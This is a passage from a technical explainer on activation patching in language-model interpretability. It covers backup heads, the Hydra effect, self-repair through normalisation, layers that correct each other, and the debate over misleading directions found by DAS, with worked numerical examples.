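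The next experiment patched the models' own activations, without the edits. Both versions contain the final question and the response, so those tokens can be matched even though the suggestion shifts their positions. Patching the spaces and line breaks in Gemma recovered 11.4% of the difference between the outputs, and patching the question in DeepSeek recovered 11.3%. Patching both groups together raised recovery to 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times less. These tokens therefore carry part of the suggestion's influence, although most of the difference remains.

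KL divergence counts every change in wording, so a recovery of 16% doesn't mean that the patch removed 16% of the suggestion's effect on the verdict. Gemma, for example, also became more likely to write "determine" than "choose". A metric comparing the letters for "yes" and "no" at the end of the response would measure the verdict more directly, but would miss changes in how the model describes the situation.

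A suggestion can make the model describe the author as rude early in its response, and that description can then influence the verdict. Holding the response fixed also removes this effect, because both runs contain the same description. The method can't locate where the model first processes the suggestion, because the suggestion's tokens have no counterpart in the shorter prompt. The shorter prompt contains no opinion, so the pair can't separate the effect of this particular opinion from that of any added sentence. A prompt suggesting that the author is in the right would be a useful control, and it could be almost the same length as the longer prompt.

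## When a patch misleads: backup components and patched directions

Patching can give misleading scores even with a well-matched second prompt and a suitable metric. A component the model relies on can get a low score because later components make up for the change. Patching a direction can also create a combination of values that neither prompt produces, which can result in a high score even if the model doesn't rely on that direction.

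### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

If a researcher ablates one of GPT-2 small's name movers in the names task, a backup head that normally contributes little starts performing the same function, so the name mover looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an OR arrangement.

Wang and colleagues, who discovered these heads, suspected that they result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's outputs on other prompts.

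One study compared two measures of a layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change from an ordinary patch, where all later layers can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other layer keeps its clean output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage could spread through later layers.

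To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded each later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. The table illustrates the pattern with invented numbers.

| Direct contribution to the right answer | Clean run | First layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sum | +1.6 | +1.0 |

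The ablation removes a contribution of 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6. In the real model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The response usually involved only one later attention layer and several late MLP layers.

The later attention layer contributes almost nothing in the clean run, so its response to the patch hides part of the first layer's role. But the MLP layer already cancels 0.4 of the first layer's contribution in the clean run, reducing it from 2.0 to a net 1.6. The patch therefore understates the net contribution by 1.0.

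McGrath and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss. They also mention superposition as a possible cause.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

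self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by dividing every measured effect by 0.3.

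Even heads in the last layer, with no attention or MLP layer after them, showed some self-repair. It comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output often shortens the final vector, so dividing by its length leaves all the other contributions slightly larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect

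Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalisation alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for about 30% of self-repair overall. When they replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with values from other text, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most. It shrank on all of those tokens when they replaced the output with zeros.

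Using the logit difference between two verbs as the metric largely avoids this problem. The same ratio of 1.02 changes a clean difference of −2.0 by only 0.04, because normalisation rescales the difference instead of the much larger logit.

Other causes involve later components that normally reduce a prediction. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the effect to small sets of MLP neurons that erase earlier outputs, and different neurons do this on different prompts. If an ablation removes the output, these neurons have less to erase. Rushing and Nanda also cite work that partly explains the backup behaviour in the names task by copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict. They also discuss the more speculative idea that each layer refines the current prediction. If so, later layers would reduce some of the errors a patch introduces.

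### Layers that correct each other without any patch

Some of this compensation occurs in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

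Models learn this behaviour. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer changed its correction roughly in proportion. A patch to one layer's output should therefore also change the next layer's correction.

This makes direct contributions harder to interpret than patching results. A feature can push strongly toward "are" at one layer and lose part of its effect at the next, in every run. An ordinary patch measures what remains after the correction, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, so results on compensation in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

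### Detecting compensation

The simplest check is to compare the direct and total effects. If the total effect is much smaller, the researcher can look for later components whose contributions changed, then repeat the patch while holding one of them at its clean value. In the table's example, holding the later attention layer at its clean value of +0.1 gives a drop of 1.6, which is the first layer's net contribution in the clean run. The researcher can also patch the suspected backup together with the original component, or use denoising, which can reveal both components separately.

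The comparison works only for components that write to the last token's residual stream. In a sentence with a relative clause, a plural feature at the subject has zero direct effect on the verb, however important it is, because an attention head must first move its information to the last token. Researchers can instead measure such a component's effect on a later component, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did when they traced grammatical number through Pythia-70M.

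Compensation usually weakens a component's measured effect without eliminating it. With 70% compensation, a contribution of 2.0 still produces an effect of 0.6, which would be easy to see among the agreement features. Small contributions are more likely to fall below a threshold. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda studied agreement separately, so the amount of compensation in agreement is uncertain.

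### Patching a direction the model does not use

The opposite failure can occur when a researcher patches a single direction inside a component, such as one learned by DAS. For a direction v of length one,

patched activation = clean activation + (patch activation · v − clean activation · v) × v

Patching a direction v changes only the activation's component along v and leaves the rest at its clean value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't use v.

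Suppose a component has two coordinates. The first is −2 on "The teacher" and +2 on "The teachers", but no later layer depends on it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but raising it by 1 would raise the metric by 2.2. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The information about grammatical number that the model uses passes through another component.

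Now take v = (0.71, 0.71), the sum of the two directions scaled to length one. The clean activation has a value of −1.41 along v and the patch activation has +1.41, so the difference is 2.83:

patched activation = (−2, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now 2, which raises the metric by 4.4. The table compares this with other patches to the same component.

| Patch | Resulting activation | Metric |
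|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | −2.0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | −2.0 |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | −2.0 |
| Both coordinates | (2, 0) | −2.0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) | +2.4 |

The last patch gives exactly the value for "The teachers", although replacing the whole component changes nothing. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second coordinate, which never varies without the patch.

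Another way to describe the same example is that the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both carry the noun's number, and their effects on the output cancel. Patching only one of them removes the cancellation. Delisle and Tan describe pairs of SAE features that cancel in a similar way, so using SAE features instead of learned directions doesn't completely prevent the problem.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

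Makelov and colleagues found a close match to this example in the names task. The MLP of layer 8, counting from 0, lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons produce an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. The output can still point in the direction the name movers depend on.

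They used DAS to find one direction among this layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. Patching along either direction was meant to make the model prefer the repeated name. The "connected part" in the table is what remains of a direction after removing the part that doesn't affect later computation. For the residual stream direction, the removed part is whatever doesn't affect the three main name movers' queries.

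| Patch at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Here 100% means the two names end up equally probable, so a full reversal would be about 200%. These percentages aren't comparable with the normalised effects in the teacher example.

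Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that can't affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction passes both tests. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78).

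The best reason to distrust the MLP direction comes from a control experiment. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore seems to exist because of the layer's position between the two groups of heads, not because of anything the layer has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole layer. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

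### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information over many neurons, and argue that the test for an illusion also classifies genuine directions as illusory.

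Their example is a small network from the original paper. It copies an input x into three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron = x

The third neuron carries the signal. If the clean input is 1 and the patch input is 5, patching this neuron changes the output from 1 to 5. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part raises the output only to 1.8. The test would wrongly reject this neuron because only 20% of the effect remains.

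However, this result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction of the connected part, which requires rescaling it to length one, giving (0, 0.89, 0.45). The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. The misleading direction, the sum of the first two neurons, also passes after rescaling, because this network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction. The small network therefore doesn't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where an MLP layer has 768 outputs.

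Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, so they consider a direction that reverses only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They warn that a patch can remove a large percentage of the logit difference without changing anything important. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference.

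The second point is valid in general but matters less here, because the average logit difference was about 3.5. A 46.7% reduction lowers it by about 1.6, which divides the odds by about 5. The original paper had also argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the output this much is important even if it rarely reverses an answer on its own.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce the second prompt's answer. To show that a direction represents something more general, a researcher would have to fit it on many facts and test it on others.

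Makelov and colleagues published a revised version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), at a conference. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined as a co-author. The revision keeps the term "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Its main text doesn't respond to the reply directly.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the expected answer in 70% of cases, while one in the MLP layer did so in 4%. They disagree mostly about whether a direction has to carry information in ordinary runs to count as an explanation. It should if the goal is to find the features that make a model choose "are" over "is". Otherwise, a successful patch shows only that a researcher could change the verb by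 patching that direction.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

In the small network, patching the third neuron and patching the sum of the first two both turn the output for one input into the output for any other. More prompts wouldn't help to decide between them. For a direction (a, b, c) of length one, the patch works perfectly whenever

(a + c) × (2b + c) = 1

Infinitely many directions satisfy this equation, including (0, 0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71, 0). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between true and misleading directions is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles. Wu and colleagues similarly compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways.

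In GPT-2, a rotation that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP layer's neurons with the outputs of attention heads. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because heads and MLP layers tend to do different work. The preference for the explanation that the direction isn't genuine depends on this assumption, which is reasonable, but patching results alone don't establish it.

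### Checks for a patched direction

Some checks that work for single features fail for patched directions. One check requires a feature's natural values to separate singular from plural subjects. It exposed 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M, but the misleading direction in the two-coordinate example would pass, because its values are −1.41 and +1.41 on the two prompts. Testing on new sentences reveals overfitting, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 passed this check too, keeping its effect on new names and templates.

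Patching the whole component is more informative than patching a single direction. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the component has none, either the direction is misleading or the component contains signals that cancel. Removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch gives further evidence. Repeating the search with random weights, as a control, shows whether it would have found a direction anyway.

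A researcher can also check whether the patch produces values outside the model's normal range. In GPT-2, the MLP layer's output barely differed between the two orders of names along the direction that affects the name movers, but after the patch it differed strongly. Unusual values are a warning, but they don't prove that a direction is misleading, because patching the correct neuron in the small network also gives values that no input produces, (1, 0, 5).

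Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because nothing at that token can bypass it. The search method matters too, because DAS looks for any direction that changes the output and can therefore combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà instead took their number direction in Gemma 2B from the natural variation in a head's outputs. In the two-coordinate example, that method would find the first coordinate, and patching it would correctly show no effect.
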